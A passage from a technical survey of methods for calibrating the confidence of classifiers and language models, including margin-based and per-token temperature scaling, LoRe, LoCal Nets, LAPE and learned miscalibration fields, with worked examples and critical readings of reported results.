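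exp(−m/T) ≤ S ≤ (K − 1) exp(−m/T).

The lower bound counts only the runner-up, and the upper bound assumes that all the other classes tie with it. For p above 0.5, solving for T gives

m / ln((K − 1)/S) ≤ T ≤ m / ln(1/S).

With ten classes, a target of 0.8 and a margin of 2, the temperature must lie between 0.56 and 1.44. If only the largest logit were known, any positive temperature would be possible. The range widens in proportion to the margin, although Guo, Tao and colleagues state that it narrows. With two classes, the margin determines the temperature exactly.

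The argument is incomplete because it assumes the target confidence is known. Calibration is difficult because nobody knows the right target for an input, and the inequality doesn't specify it. Experiments are needed to show whether the margin helps to find it.

SMART also replaces NLL with a smoothed ECE, in which each answer counts partly towards several neighbouring bins so that the loss changes gradually. Guo, Tao and colleagues adopted it after fitting their margin function by NLL on an ImageNet classifier. Between the 30th and 80th passes through the data, NLL fell by 15% while ECE rose by 8%. This can happen even when training works correctly, because NLL also falls when right answers are better separated from wrong ones.

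They compared SMART with earlier methods on two ImageNet classifiers, among others. ResNet-50 is an older type of network and ViT-B/16 is a transformer, the type that also underlies language models:

| Calibrator | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0365 | 0.0562 |
| One temperature | 0.0217 | 0.0360 |
| Yang and colleagues' learned groups | 0.0244 | 0.0439 |
| Tomani and colleagues' network | 0.0095 | 0.0123 |
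| A smooth curve fitted to confidence | 0.0062 | 0.0091 |
| SMART | 0.0052 | 0.0048 |

The test set has 40,000 images, on which perfectly calibrated confidences would have an ECE of about 0.005 by chance. SMART therefore left almost no miscalibration that ECE could detect. The comparison confirms that Tomani and colleagues' method does better than a single temperature. Learned groups did worse than a single temperature on all six ImageNet classifiers in the study, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported small gains. The study did not include Joy and colleagues' method or Ding and colleagues', so it cannot show whether using features improves on using the logits alone.

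Most of SMART's improvement did not depend on the margin. When Guo, Tao and colleagues gave the same small network the confidence instead of the margin, ECE was 0.0097 for ResNet-50 and 0.0075 for ViT-B/16. For ViT-B/16, a flexible function of confidence therefore accounts for the fall from 0.0360 to 0.0075, and the margin accounts for the rest of the improvement. The ordinary smooth curve did nearly as well. A single temperature had left a large error on these classifiers mainly because its curve had the wrong shape.

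The loss mattered as much as the function. These are the ECEs for ViT-B/16 with each loss:

| Temperature | Fitted by NLL | Fitted by smoothed ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One for all images | 0.0373 | 0.0308 |
| From the ten largest logits | 0.0569 | 0.0077 |
| From the margin | 0.0362 | 0.0048 |

The margin function was hardly better than a single temperature when both were fitted by NLL, and the new loss improved a single temperature only a little. The large gain required both the margin function and the new loss. For ResNet-50, the margin function already reached 0.0093 with NLL.

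A method trained on a form of ECE has an advantage when ECE is also the main test. NLL would be a useful check, but the study reports it only for SMART and the uncalibrated networks. SMART lowered NLL from 1.537 to 1.053 for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which shows that it did not simply flatten the confidences, but a single temperature would also have lowered NLL. On CIFAR-100 networks trained with focal loss, SMART raised NLL slightly, for example from 0.880 to 0.884.

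The margin evidently carries some information about errors, but how the temperature should vary with it depends on the classifier. For ResNet-50, the fitted temperature rose almost linearly with the margin. For ViT-B/16, it was high for narrow and wide margins and lower in between. Neither temperature simply fell as the margin widened, although Guo, Tao and colleagues describe the margin as a measure of how hard an image is, which suggests that narrow margins should get higher temperatures.

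SMART also had low calibration errors on altered data, such as 0.0092 for ResNet-50 on sketches of the ImageNet classes. A single temperature reduced the error there from 0.223 to 0.0206. That temperature was almost certainly fitted on sketches, because one fitted on photographs, where the uncalibrated error was only 0.0365, could hardly have reduced the error so much. SMART was probably fitted on sketches too. If so, the result shows that SMART can be fitted to a new kind of data with labelled examples, but not that a calibrator fitted on photographs keeps working on sketches. Guo, Tao and colleagues acknowledge that SMART can get worse on data it was not fitted to.

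### A temperature for every token

A language model computes a softmax before every token, so one answer can involve hundreds of temperatures. Most tokens in a response are easy to predict from grammar or earlier words, and only a few carry the answer. A single temperature fitted to all of them mostly reflects the easy ones. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives each token its own temperature to correct the overconfidence that chat models acquire from training on human preferences.

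The input to T is the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers that the model converts into logits. One additional transformer layer reads the hidden states so far and returns a number τ for the next token. Multiplying the logits by exp(τ) is the same as dividing them by a temperature of exp(−τ). This temperature is always positive, so the most likely next token never changes.

Xie and colleagues fitted the layer on a general collection of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. They counted a prediction as right if the chat model's top token matched the next token in GPT-4's answer. This standard is crude because a different wording of the same fact counts as an error, but it requires no labelled questions from the task where the confidences will be used.

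In this setting, training the layer with NLL can increase confidence in a wrong token. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.30 but the correct token is the runner-up at 0.25, and 1,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.45. A temperature of 0.5 moves nearly all of the 1,000 tokens' probability to the top two. The correct token rises to 0.41, so NLL falls, but the wrong token rises to 0.59. Xie and colleagues therefore use NLL only when the top token is correct. When it is wrong, their loss pushes the probabilities towards being equal across the vocabulary.

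A weight α sets the strength of that pull. Unlike NLL, this loss is not lowest when confidence equals accuracy. If there were only two possible tokens and α were 0.5, a top token that is right 60% of the time would minimize the loss at a confidence of 0.8. The weight therefore has to be tuned. On MMLU, raising α from 0.1 to 0.6 lowered ECE from 0.197 to 0.113, but 0.6 made calibration worse on TriviaQA, so Xie and colleagues chose 0.5. They compared these values on benchmarks that they also used for the final test.

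The models were three chat models from 2023. For MMLU, the confidence is the probability of the chosen option among the options on offer. For the free-form answers in TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, it is the average token probability. The last column below gives the Brier score for always stating the model's accuracy:

| Model and questions | ECE, none | ECE, one T | ECE, per token | Brier, one T | Brier, per token | Brier, constant |
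|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 | 0.295 | 0.227 | 0.249 |
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.224 | 0.217 | 0.242 |
| Llama-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 | 0.463 | 0.264 | 0.218 |
| Llama-2-13B, TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 | 0.185 | 0.200 | 0.218 |
| Qwen-7B, MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.245 |
| Qwen-7B, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 | 0.308 | 0.303 | 0.250 |
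| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 | 0.262 | 0.188 | 0.177 |

Token temperatures gave a lower ECE than a single temperature in every row, often by a wide margin. Results were mixed on TriviaQA, where Qwen-7B barely improved and Llama-2-13B's Brier score was worse than with a single temperature. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the remaining error was so large that assigning the same confidence to every answer would have scored better for all three models. But choosing that constant requires labelled answers to TruthfulQA questions, which Xie and colleagues' method doesn't need.

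Qwen-7B on MMLU gives the best evidence that the hidden states helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the gap between confidence and accuracy were the same for every answer, the fall in ECE from 0.093 to 0.050 would explain a fall of 0.006 in the Brier score, but the score fell by 0.025. Uneven gaps could account for part of the difference. For the two Llama models on MMLU, better calibration explains most of the improvement in the Brier score.

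As with SMART, much of the gain came from the loss. Token temperatures fitted with ordinary NLL lowered Llama-2-7B's ECE on MMLU to 0.226, compared with 0.270 for a single temperature. Fitting them with the new loss lowered it to 0.125. Xie and colleagues fitted their single temperature by NLL, so their results don't show how well one temperature would do with the new loss. They also did not test a temperature fitted on multiple-choice questions, an approach that worked well for the four chat models in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

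Xie and colleagues used the new temperatures only to score text that the original model had already generated. If the new temperatures were used to generate text, a model that always picks the most likely token would produce the same text as before, but one that samples its tokens at random would not. Mattei and Loureiro even construct a two-token model in which raising the temperature at both steps makes the text less varied over part of the temperature range.

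### What no temperature can repair

Dividing logits by a positive number moves all the probabilities closer together or further apart. It cannot move probability from one class to another in the way that a bias towards one class requires. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs always makes the cat logit 1 too high. Let d be the cat logit minus the dog logit, so the true probability of a cat is σ(d − 1) instead of σ(d):

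| d | Answer | Confidence | True chance of being right | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cat | 0.88 | 0.73 | 2 |
| 0.5 | Cat | 0.62 | 0.38 | None works |
| −2 | Dog | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

The photographs in the first and last rows have the same margin and the same sorted logits, so SMART would give both the same temperature, as would the network from Tomani and colleagues. A function that takes features as input could learn to give them different temperatures. No temperature can correct the middle row, because with two options the top answer's confidence is never below 0.5. With K options the limit is 1/K, so on four-option questions the confidence stays at or above 0.25 even if the model is right less often than that, as can happen with trick questions.

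Temperatures also leave the order of the lower-ranked classes unchanged, which matters to anyone who uses the full list of probabilities, for example to decide which disease to test for second. They can also distort the predicted share of each class. If a classifier gives 60 photographs a 0.55 probability of showing a cat and 40 photographs a 0.05 probability, its probabilities add up to 35 cats. A temperature of 2 raises that total to 39, regardless of how many photographs actually show cats.

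Subtracting 1 from the cat logit corrects all three rows of the table and changes the middle answer to "dog". Platt scaling can do this with its intercept when there are two classes. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own slope and offset, can do it when there are more. But adjusting classes separately can change the top answer, which can reduce accuracy. In Guo, Tao and colleagues' tests, giving each class its own temperature lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy from 81.1% to 79.6%.

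## Corrections from similar labelled examples

Learning groups or a temperature function means fitting another model, which can overfit. A calibrator can instead keep its labelled examples and, for each new input, look up the most similar ones and check how often the original model was right on them. This assumes that the original model is about equally likely to be right on similar inputs, so the calibrator needs an embedding that places inputs with similar chances of a correct prediction close together.

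### Local calibration error and LoRe

Luo and colleagues use similar examples both to measure miscalibration and to correct it. For a new input x, they take the labelled examples in the same confidence bin. Let cᵢ be the confidence of example i, let yᵢ be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let kᵢ be the example's similarity to x, between 0 and 1. The local calibration error at x is

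|Σ kᵢ(cᵢ − yᵢ)| / Σ kᵢ,

which is the gap between confidence and accuracy with closer examples counting for more. Their calibrator, LoRe (short for "local recalibration"), replaces the confidence with the weighted accuracy:

Σ kᵢyᵢ / Σ kᵢ.

If all the similarities are equal, this is histogram binning. Suppose a model answers a law question with confidence 0.7, and the bin holds five calibration answers, also with confidence 0.7:

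| Calibration answer | Similarity to the new question | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | No |
| 2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.6 | No |
| 4 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.1 | Yes |

Histogram binning gives 3/5 = 0.6. The similarities add up to 2.5, and right answers account for 1.0 of that, so LoRe gives 1.0/2.5 = 0.4. The gap for the whole bin is 0.1, but the local error at the new question is 0.3.

The similarity is exp(−D/γ), where D is the average difference between the coordinates of the two embeddings and γ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Halving γ squares every similarity and changes the result to 0.36, while doubling γ takes the square root of every similarity and changes it to 0.47. A very wide neighbourhood gives 0.6, as histogram binning does, and a very narrow one gives 0, because the closest answer was wrong.

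Uneven weights also reduce the effective number of examples, (Σ kᵢ)² / Σ kᵢ², which is about 3.4 here instead of 5. An accuracy estimated from 3.4 examples has a standard error of about 0.27. Luo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of labels needed to estimate the local error accurately for every input. This limit depends on the most isolated input and rises 16-fold if the average similarity around that input halves.

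For photographs, the embeddings come from Inception-v3, a separate image network, and their 2,048 numbers are reduced to two or three with t-SNE or to 50 with PCA. PCA gives a fixed formula that works on any new image, but standard t-SNE does not, so using it on new inputs would require an extra step. For tabular data, the embedding comes from the classifier's own last hidden layer.

In the best-calibrated ImageNet bin, the average local error was nearly seven times the overall gap because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In the worst-calibrated bin, the overall gap was 0.0746 and the average local error was 0.0629. Most images in that bin therefore seem to have had errors in the same direction, which a global calibrator can correct. The case for LoRe is stronger in bins where opposite errors cancel out.

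### Results for groups that LoRe never sees

Luo and colleagues tested whether LoRe also calibrates groups of people without knowing who belongs to which group. One classifier predicted whether a US neighbourhood's violent crime rate was above the median, with neighbourhoods grouped by their most common race. Another predicted hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with people grouped by hair type, such as wavy or straight. The measure is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence bin of any group:

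| Calibrator | Crime | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.588 | 0.407 |
| One temperature | 0.521 | 0.532 |
| Histogram binning | 0.515 | 0.218 |
| One temperature per group | 0.423 | 0.673 |
| Histogram binning per group | 0.542 | 0.260 |
| LoRe with t-SNE | 0.351 | 0.165 |

LoRe did better than calibrators fitted separately to the known groups, probably because some groups had too few examples for a separate fit. For hair colour, ordinary histogram binning accounted for most of the improvement.

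The measure is noisy because it reports only the worst bin. The crime test set had 500 neighbourhoods, divided among five groups and five bins. In a bin with four neighbourhoods and a true accuracy of 80%, the gap would average 0.16 by chance, and the largest of many such gaps would be much bigger. Averaging over 60 training runs makes the comparison between methods more reliable, but 0.351 is still not a typical error for any group.

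The isotonic regression baseline also looks broken, because a correct fit on 1,000 labels should not produce the results it got when predicting violent reoffending. It raised ECE from 0.036 to 0.344, and its Brier score of 0.253 and NLL of 0.707 are almost what a model would get by always predicting 0.5.

LoRe made overall calibration slightly worse in some tests. When the classifier predicted hair colour for groups defined by hair type, ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.028 and NLL from 0.617 to 0.623. When it predicted hair type for groups defined by colour, ECE rose from 0.011 to 0.026. Histogram binning raised ECE by nearly as much in both cases, so most of the increase came from replacing a well-calibrated score with bin averages.

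On ImageNet, LoRe had the lowest ECE, at 0.007 compared with 0.011 for isotonic regression and 0.012 for histogram binning. But its NLL was 0.955, slightly worse than histogram binning's 0.952 and isotonic regression's 0.945. If the neighbours had provided much information about which answers were wrong, LoRe's NLL should have been lower than that of the global methods. LoRe still had lower local errors than the global methods for most neighbourhood widths, even when Luo and colleagues measured them with a different network's embedding. In a simulation where the classifier could output "unsure" for a small penalty, LoRe gave the best results over a wide range of penalties.

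LoRe changes only the confidence and always keeps the model's answer. On a question with two possible answers, it can assign the chosen answer a 40% chance of being right, which temperature scaling cannot do at any temperature.

### LoCal Nets: many classes and no look-up

LoRe corrects one number per answer, but some users, such as a doctor weighing several diagnoses, need every class's probability. Barbera, Perini and colleagues extend local calibration to the full list of probabilities in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2026). Each class's frequency among inputs close to x should roughly match its predicted probability at x.

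Their method, LoCal Nets, trains a small network on the calibration set. It takes the classifier's features and produces a new, shorter embedding and new logits. The loss has two parts:

1. The distance between the predicted probabilities and the class frequencies among similar examples in the new embedding.
2. The NLL of those neighbourhood frequencies, multiplied by a weight that the developer tunes.

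The second part is necessary because the first has a trivial solution. The network could place every input at the same point and always predict each class's overall frequency. Predictions and neighbourhood frequencies would then match perfectly, just as always stating 0.61 gives an ECE of zero. The second part penalizes this solution because neighbourhoods that mix all the classes predict labels badly.

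The network needs neighbours only during training. Afterwards, it computes probabilities directly, without storing or searching the calibration set.

Barbera and colleagues compared it with global methods and with KCal, an earlier method that learns an embedding and uses the neighbourhood frequencies themselves as predictions. Dirichlet calibration, one of the global methods, multiplies the logarithms of the predicted probabilities by a fitted matrix, adds an offset and applies softmax. These are the NLLs, with accuracy in brackets:

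| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Kidney cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.494 (88.4%) | 1.502 (67.0%) | 2.100 (60.3%) |
| One temperature | 0.362 (88.4%) | 1.277 (67.0%) | 1.112 (60.3%) |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.332 (89.0%) | 1.154 (69.0%) | 1.052 (61.7%) |
| KCal | 0.340 (89.3%) | 1.351 (67.9%) | 1.021 (63.2%) |
| LoCal Nets | 0.347 (88.8%) | 1.125 (68.8%) | 1.012 (63.0%) |

LoCal Nets had the lowest average local error on all three datasets, but only narrowly beat KCal on CIFAR-10 (0.0079 against 0.0086) and the kidney cells (0.0144 against 0.0165). Dirichlet calibration had a lower ECE than LoCal Nets on both of these datasets. It also had a better NLL on CIFAR-10 and came close on CIFAR-100, although it uses no features. Most of the improvement over a single temperature on CIFAR-100 therefore came from treating the classes differently, which a global calibrator can do.

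### LAPE: mixing a global calibrator with local frequencies

KCal relies entirely on neighbours, and LoRe keeps only the confidence bin from the original score. Wang, Yu and Ming (2026), in *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement*, start from a global calibrator and move away from it only where nearby labels support a change. They call the method Local Adaptive Probability Estimation, or LAPE. The corrected probability of class k is

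p(k) = (1 − α) · g(k) + α · f(k),

where g(k) is the global calibrator's probability, f(k) is the frequency of class k among the m nearest calibration examples, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. To avoid probabilities of zero, the frequency is f(k) = (nₖ + 1/K) / (m + 1), where nₖ is the number of neighbours in class k and K is the number of classes.

LAPE searches for neighbours among all calibration examples, whatever their confidence, whereas LoRe searches only within one confidence bin. LAPE also counts how many neighbours belong to each class, rather than how many the model classified correctly.

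A simulation shows why Wang and colleagues mix the two sources. They generated data with known true probabilities and compared an uncalibrated classifier with the label frequencies of the 50 nearest examples. Near the boundary between the classes, where the true probability was between 0.35 and 0.65, the frequencies had an average error of 0.097, compared with 0.107 for the classifier. The frequencies were less accurate elsewhere, and their average error over all inputs was 0.106, compared with 0.094 for the classifier.

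LAPE therefore chooses both α and m separately for each new input. It hides the label of one neighbour at a time, predicts that label from the global calibrator and the other neighbours, and records the NLL, giving closer neighbours more weight. It then uses the α and m with the lowest total NLL.

Suppose the global calibrator gives a photograph a probability of 0.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog, and two of its nine nearest neighbours are cats and seven are dogs. For simplicity, let the neighbours all be equally close and have the same global probabilities as the photograph. The average NLL for the hidden labels is then:

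| α | NLL for hidden labels | New probability of cat | New probability of dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.754 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.658 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.627 | 0.325 | 0.675 |
| 1 | 0.651 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

LAPE would set α to about 0.75. Relying on neighbours alone is slightly worse, because hiding one of the two cats leaves one cat among eight neighbours, so the predicted probability of a cat becomes very low.

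One synthetic test shows the benefit of choosing α for each input. The data had two zones, and the classifier was well fitted in only one of them. Its NLL was 0.047 in that good zone and 0.302 in the bad one. A fixed α of 0.8 with 30 neighbours lowered the NLL to 0.077 in the bad zone but raised it to 0.316 in the good one. LAPE, which chooses α for each input, lowered it to 0.030 in the bad zone and left it at 0.047 in the good one.

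However, the choice depends on few labels. With n calibration examples, the number of neighbours, m, ranges from about √n/10 to √n/2, which is 10 to 50 for 10,000 examples but only one to seven for 200.

Wang and colleagues prove that LAPE's probabilities approach the true ones as the calibration set grows. The proof assumes that the true probabilities depend only on the embedding and change smoothly across it, so it does not contradict Zhao and colleagues' result that nobody can guarantee calibration for single inputs. The proof also guarantees little for calibration sets of realistic size. In an embedding with d dimensions, the neighbourhood's radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of labels, so halving the radius takes 2^(2d) times as many labels. That is 16 times as many with two dimensions and about a trillion times as many with 20. Real embeddings often vary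 mainly along a few directions, which makes the problem less severe. In a synthetic test, adding LAPE to a single temperature reduced NLL by 3.6% with 10 dimensions and by 1.7% with 200.

### Using the same labels twice

Fitting the global calibrator and searching for α both require labelled examples. If both use the same ones, the global calibrator's probabilities will be more accurate for those examples than for new inputs. LAPE then relies too much on the global calibrator and sets α too low.

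Cross-fitting avoids this without setting any labels aside. Wang and colleagues divide the calibration set into five parts and fit the global calibrator five times, leaving out a different part each time. Each example gets its global probabilities from the fit that did not use its label. They then fit the global calibrator once more on the whole set and use that fit for new inputs.

They tested this with 200 labels and a decision tree as the global step, averaging over 20 runs:

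| Use of the labels | NLL | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels in both steps | 1.388 | 0.332 | 64.9% |
| Half the labels in each step | 0.620 | 0.096 | 68.2% |
| Cross-fitting | 0.595 | 0.076 | 70.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from not reusing labels, and cross-fitting adds a little more because each step has more data. Reusing labels should do much less harm with a single temperature than with a flexible decision tree, because only the tree can nearly memorize 200 labels.

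### A test built to defeat global calibrators

In another synthetic test, Wang and colleagues started from known true probabilities and distorted them differently in each region, so no global curve can undo all the distortions. The probabilities became overconfident in some regions, underconfident in others, and shifted towards particular classes in some.

They scored the results by ECE, NLL and adaptive calibration error (ACE). Unlike ECE, ACE includes the probability of every class, not only the top one, and its bins contain equal numbers of examples instead of covering equal ranges of confidence. For each class, it sorts the inputs by that class's predicted probability, divides them into bins and averages the gaps between predicted probability and actual frequency. It then averages over the classes. Suppose a classifier gives every input probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three classes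 whose true frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. ECE is 0 because the top class is right 60% of the time. ACE is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.13.

| Method | NLL | ECE | ACE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.001 | 0.108 | 0.110 | 60.1% |
| One temperature | 0.848 | 0.039 | 0.082 | 60.1% |
| Isotonic regression, one curve for all classes | 0.787 | 0.023 | 0.045 | 60.1% |
| Isotonic regression, one curve per class | 0.836 | 0.052 | 0.049 | 64.9% |
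| LAPE without a global calibrator | 0.796 | 0.041 | 0.038 | 65.1% |
| One temperature, then LAPE | 0.781 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 64.2% |
| Shared isotonic curve, then LAPE | 0.784 | 0.023 | 0.038 | 64.4% |

A single isotonic curve, shared by all classes and regions, did almost as well as LAPE. Its ECE was slightly lower than that of temperature scaling with LAPE (0.0228 against 0.0267), and it achieved 97% of that method's reduction in NLL. It also beat the method that predicts a temperature for each input (NLL 0.817). Wang and colleagues conclude that global calibrators are limited in this setting. That is true of a single temperature, but the more flexible isotonic curve is also global, and it left little room for improvement in ECE or NLL.

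The differences in ECE are too small to be meaningful. The accuracies suggest a test set of about 1,500 examples, on which even perfectly calibrated confidences would have an ECE of 0.02 to 0.03 by chance. The difference in ACE is clearer: 0.0452 for the shared curve and 0.0349 for temperature scaling with LAPE. This makes sense because the labels of neighbours can correct a shift towards one class, which a curve shared by all classes cannot do.

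### When the correction changes the answer

LAPE also raised accuracy from 60.1% to 64.2%. In the earlier example, it turned a photograph that the model had called a cat into a dog. With two classes, this happens whenever the neighbours favour the other class strongly enough:

α × (lead among neighbours) > (1 − α) × (lead in the global probabilities).

In the example, with α = 0.75, the left side is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and the right side is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. LAPE is therefore partly a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the calibration set.

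Calibrators are harder to compare when some of them also improve accuracy. NLL falls when a method predicts the right class more often, even if its confidence is no more accurate, and ECE is measured on a different set of answers for each method. In the synthetic test, isotonic regression with a separate curve per class used no neighbours, yet it gained even more accuracy than temperature scaling with LAPE. The rise in accuracy is therefore not evidence of local correction.

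A fairer comparison would keep the model's original answers and use LAPE's probability for each of them as the confidence. In the example, the answer would remain "cat" with a confidence of 0.325. All methods would then estimate the chance that the same answers are right, as in the tests of LoRe. If methods may change the answers, the natural baseline is the original classifier with its last layer retrained on the calibration labels. Neither the LAPE study nor the LoCal Nets study lists this baseline.

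Tests on noisy images show how large the effect can be. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and then gave it images with added noise. Both the global calibrators and LAPE used labelled noisy images. The table shows the relative change from adding LAPE to two global calibrators, a single temperature and vector scaling:

| Noise | Global calibrator | NLL | ECE | Accuracy |
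|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | One temperature | −17% | +110% | +20% |
| Mild | Vector scaling | −3% | +83% | +2% |
| Medium | One temperature | −29% | +193% | +111% |
| Medium | Vector scaling | −13% | +366% | +22% |
| Strong | One temperature | −27% | +388% | +152% |
| Strong | Vector scaling | −16% | +339% | +38% |

Across 12 starting points and three levels of noise, adding LAPE improved NLL in all 36 cases but worsened ECE in 28. With strong noise, adding it to a single temperature multiplied accuracy by 2.5 but ECE by nearly five. Since accuracy more than doubled, LAPE was mainly reclassifying images. Much of that gain was possible without using neighbours. If LAPE reached similar accuracy when added to vector scaling, vector scaling alone must have raised accuracy on the noisiest images by about 80%.

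Mixing two calibrated forecasts can cause miscalibration. Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common and the global calibrator always gives 0.5, while the local frequencies give 0.9 to one class, which is right nine times out of ten. Both are perfectly calibrated. An equal mix gives that class 0.7 but is still right 90% of the time, so its ECE is 0.2. Its NLL is 0.44, much better than the global calibrator's 0.69. The noisy images showed the same pattern of better answers with too little confidence. In the cat and dog example, LAPE would set α close to 1 and avoid the problem. When neighbours are few and imperfect, there is reason to keep some of the global forecast, and underconfidence probably follows. Fitting one more temperature after the mixing step might remove much of it.

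### How many labels the neighbours need

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of calibration labels in a synthetic test with local errors. The uncalibrated classifier was right 97.75% of the time and had an NLL of 0.1205. The other NLLs were:

| Share of calibration labels | Vector scaling | LAPE without a global calibrator | Vector scaling, then LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1116 | 0.1284 | 0.0869 |
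| 20% | 0.0974 | 0.1003 | 0.0817 |
| 40% | 0.0959 | 0.0886 | 0.0801 |
| 100% | 0.0951 | 0.0744 | 0.0727 |

With a tenth of the labels, LAPE without a global calibrator was worse than no calibration. It also raised ECE from 0.013 to 0.064 and lowered accuracy to 96.9%. Vector scaling has a fixed form, so it stopped improving at about 40% of the labels, while the neighbours kept getting more useful as labels were added.

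With all the labels, adding LAPE to vector scaling lowered NLL by 24%, while accuracy rose only from 97.68% to 97.77%. This is the best evidence that LAPE does more than reclassify. ECE rose slightly, from 0.0185 to 0.0202, and the uncalibrated classifier had the lowest ECE. The classifier was already well calibrated on average, so the improvement in NLL must come mostly from distinguishing clear cases from doubtful ones.

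### Ordinary datasets

Gains were less consistent on real data. These are the relative changes from adding LAPE to a single temperature:

| Dataset | NLL | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (census data) | −5.2% | −63% | +1.7% |
| Forest cover | −4.1% | +7% | +0.6% |
| Letter recognition | −2.5% | +20% | +0.1% |
| Space shuttle sensors | −46% | −46% | +0.1% |
| Card fraud | +1.0% | +71% | 0 |
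| Breast ultrasound | −13% | −15% | 0 |
| Chest X-rays | +0.1% | +2% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.2% | +1% | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.03% | +1% | 0 |

NLL usually improved, but ECE got worse on six of the nine datasets. The large percentages can mislead, since a 46% improvement can be very small in absolute terms if the classifier already had almost no error. The standard test set for the breast ultrasound collection has only 156 images, so its 13% figure is uncertain. Wang and colleagues measured distance in different ways on different image datasets. If they chose the measure by looking at test results, some of the small gains are due to luck.

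On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, LAPE searched for neighbours in the same features the classifier was trained on, and it barely improved on a single temperature. It helped more when the search combined features from models trained on different information. For photographs of skin lesions, one model used the image and another used the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position on the body. Averaging their calibrated probabilities gave an NLL of 0.255 for telling melanomas from harmless moles. When Wang and colleagues added neighbours found in the combined features, NLL fell to 0.224, ECE fell from 0.023 to 0.014 and accuracy rose from 89.6% to 90.7%. A new classifier trained on both kinds of information might have found the same patterns, but LAPE did not require retraining either model.

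## Regions discovered from the errors: twelve language models on four benchmarks

In the embeddings that LoRe and LAPE use, neighbouring inputs can still have opposite calibration errors. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead train the embedding on the model's calibration errors, so that inputs with similar errors end up close together. They use it to estimate what they call the miscalibration field,

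δ(x) = E[Y − f(X) | X = x],

where f(X) is now the raw confidence and Y is still 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The field is the true probability of a right answer minus the stated confidence, so it is negative where the model is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident. In the geography and law example, δ is +0.2 for geography and −0.2 for law, and its average at confidence 0.7 is zero.

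### Training an embedding on the errors

The method starts from the language model's last hidden state at the end of the prompt. A small network turns this into an embedding φ(x) of 128 numbers. Each training answer i has a residual rᵢ = yᵢ − fᵢ, which at confidence 0.7 is +0.3 for a right answer and −0.7 for a wrong one. The estimate at x is a weighted average of the residuals,

δ̂(x) = Σ kᵢrᵢ / Σ kᵢ, with kᵢ = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²),

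where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. LoRe uses similar weights, but only among answers in the same confidence bin.

The network learns to maximise the average of δ̂². If the embedding mixes geography and law questions together, their residuals cancel and δ̂ is close to zero everywhere. If it separates them, δ̂ is +0.2 for one subject and −0.2 for the other, and its mean square is 0.04. Giving each subject its own confidence lowers the Brier score by the same amount, so the objective favours embeddings that reveal correctable errors.

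The objective also favours noise. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives three answers a confidence of 0.7, and two of them are right. Each answer counts as its own neighbour during training, so moving an answer away from the others makes its local average equal to its own residual. To discourage this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add a penalty. Let mᵢ be the total weight of the neighbours around answer i, including itself. The loss is

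−(average of δ̂²) + λ × (average of max(0, m_min − mᵢ)²).

With m_min = 3 and λ = 0.2, the three answers give:

| Arrangement | Local averages | Neighbour weights | Loss without penalty | Loss with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | −0.03, −0.03, −0.03 | 3, 3, 3 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Wrong answer apart | 0.3, 0.3, −0.7 | 2, 2, 1 | −0.223 | 0.177 |
| All apart | 0.3, 0.3, −0.7 | 1, 1, 1 | −0.223 | 0.577 |

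Without the penalty, the arrangements that separate the wrong answer from the other two have the lowest loss, even though that answer was wrong only by chance. Adding the penalty gives the lowest loss to the arrangement that keeps all three together.

The experiments used m_min = 20, but the penalty only rules out small neighbourhoods. With 1,000 training answers, a network that could memorise the outcomes might put the 700 right answers in one place and the 300 wrong ones in another. It would incur no penalty, and the mean square would be 0.21. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar guard against this by using separate validation answers to choose σ, λ and when to stop training, keeping the version for which f + δ̂ has the lowest Brier score. The local averages for new inputs still come from the same training answers that shaped the embedding. Reusing labels in this way raised ECE when Yang and colleagues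 learned groups.

### Correcting the confidence

Adding δ̂ to the confidence can give an impossible probability, such as 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The correction therefore moves the confidence part of the way towards 1 if δ̂ is positive, or towards 0 if it is negative. It covers a fraction tanh(α|δ̂|) of that distance, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the size of the estimated error grows. The validation answers determine α. With α = 1 and δ̂ = 0.2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.92.

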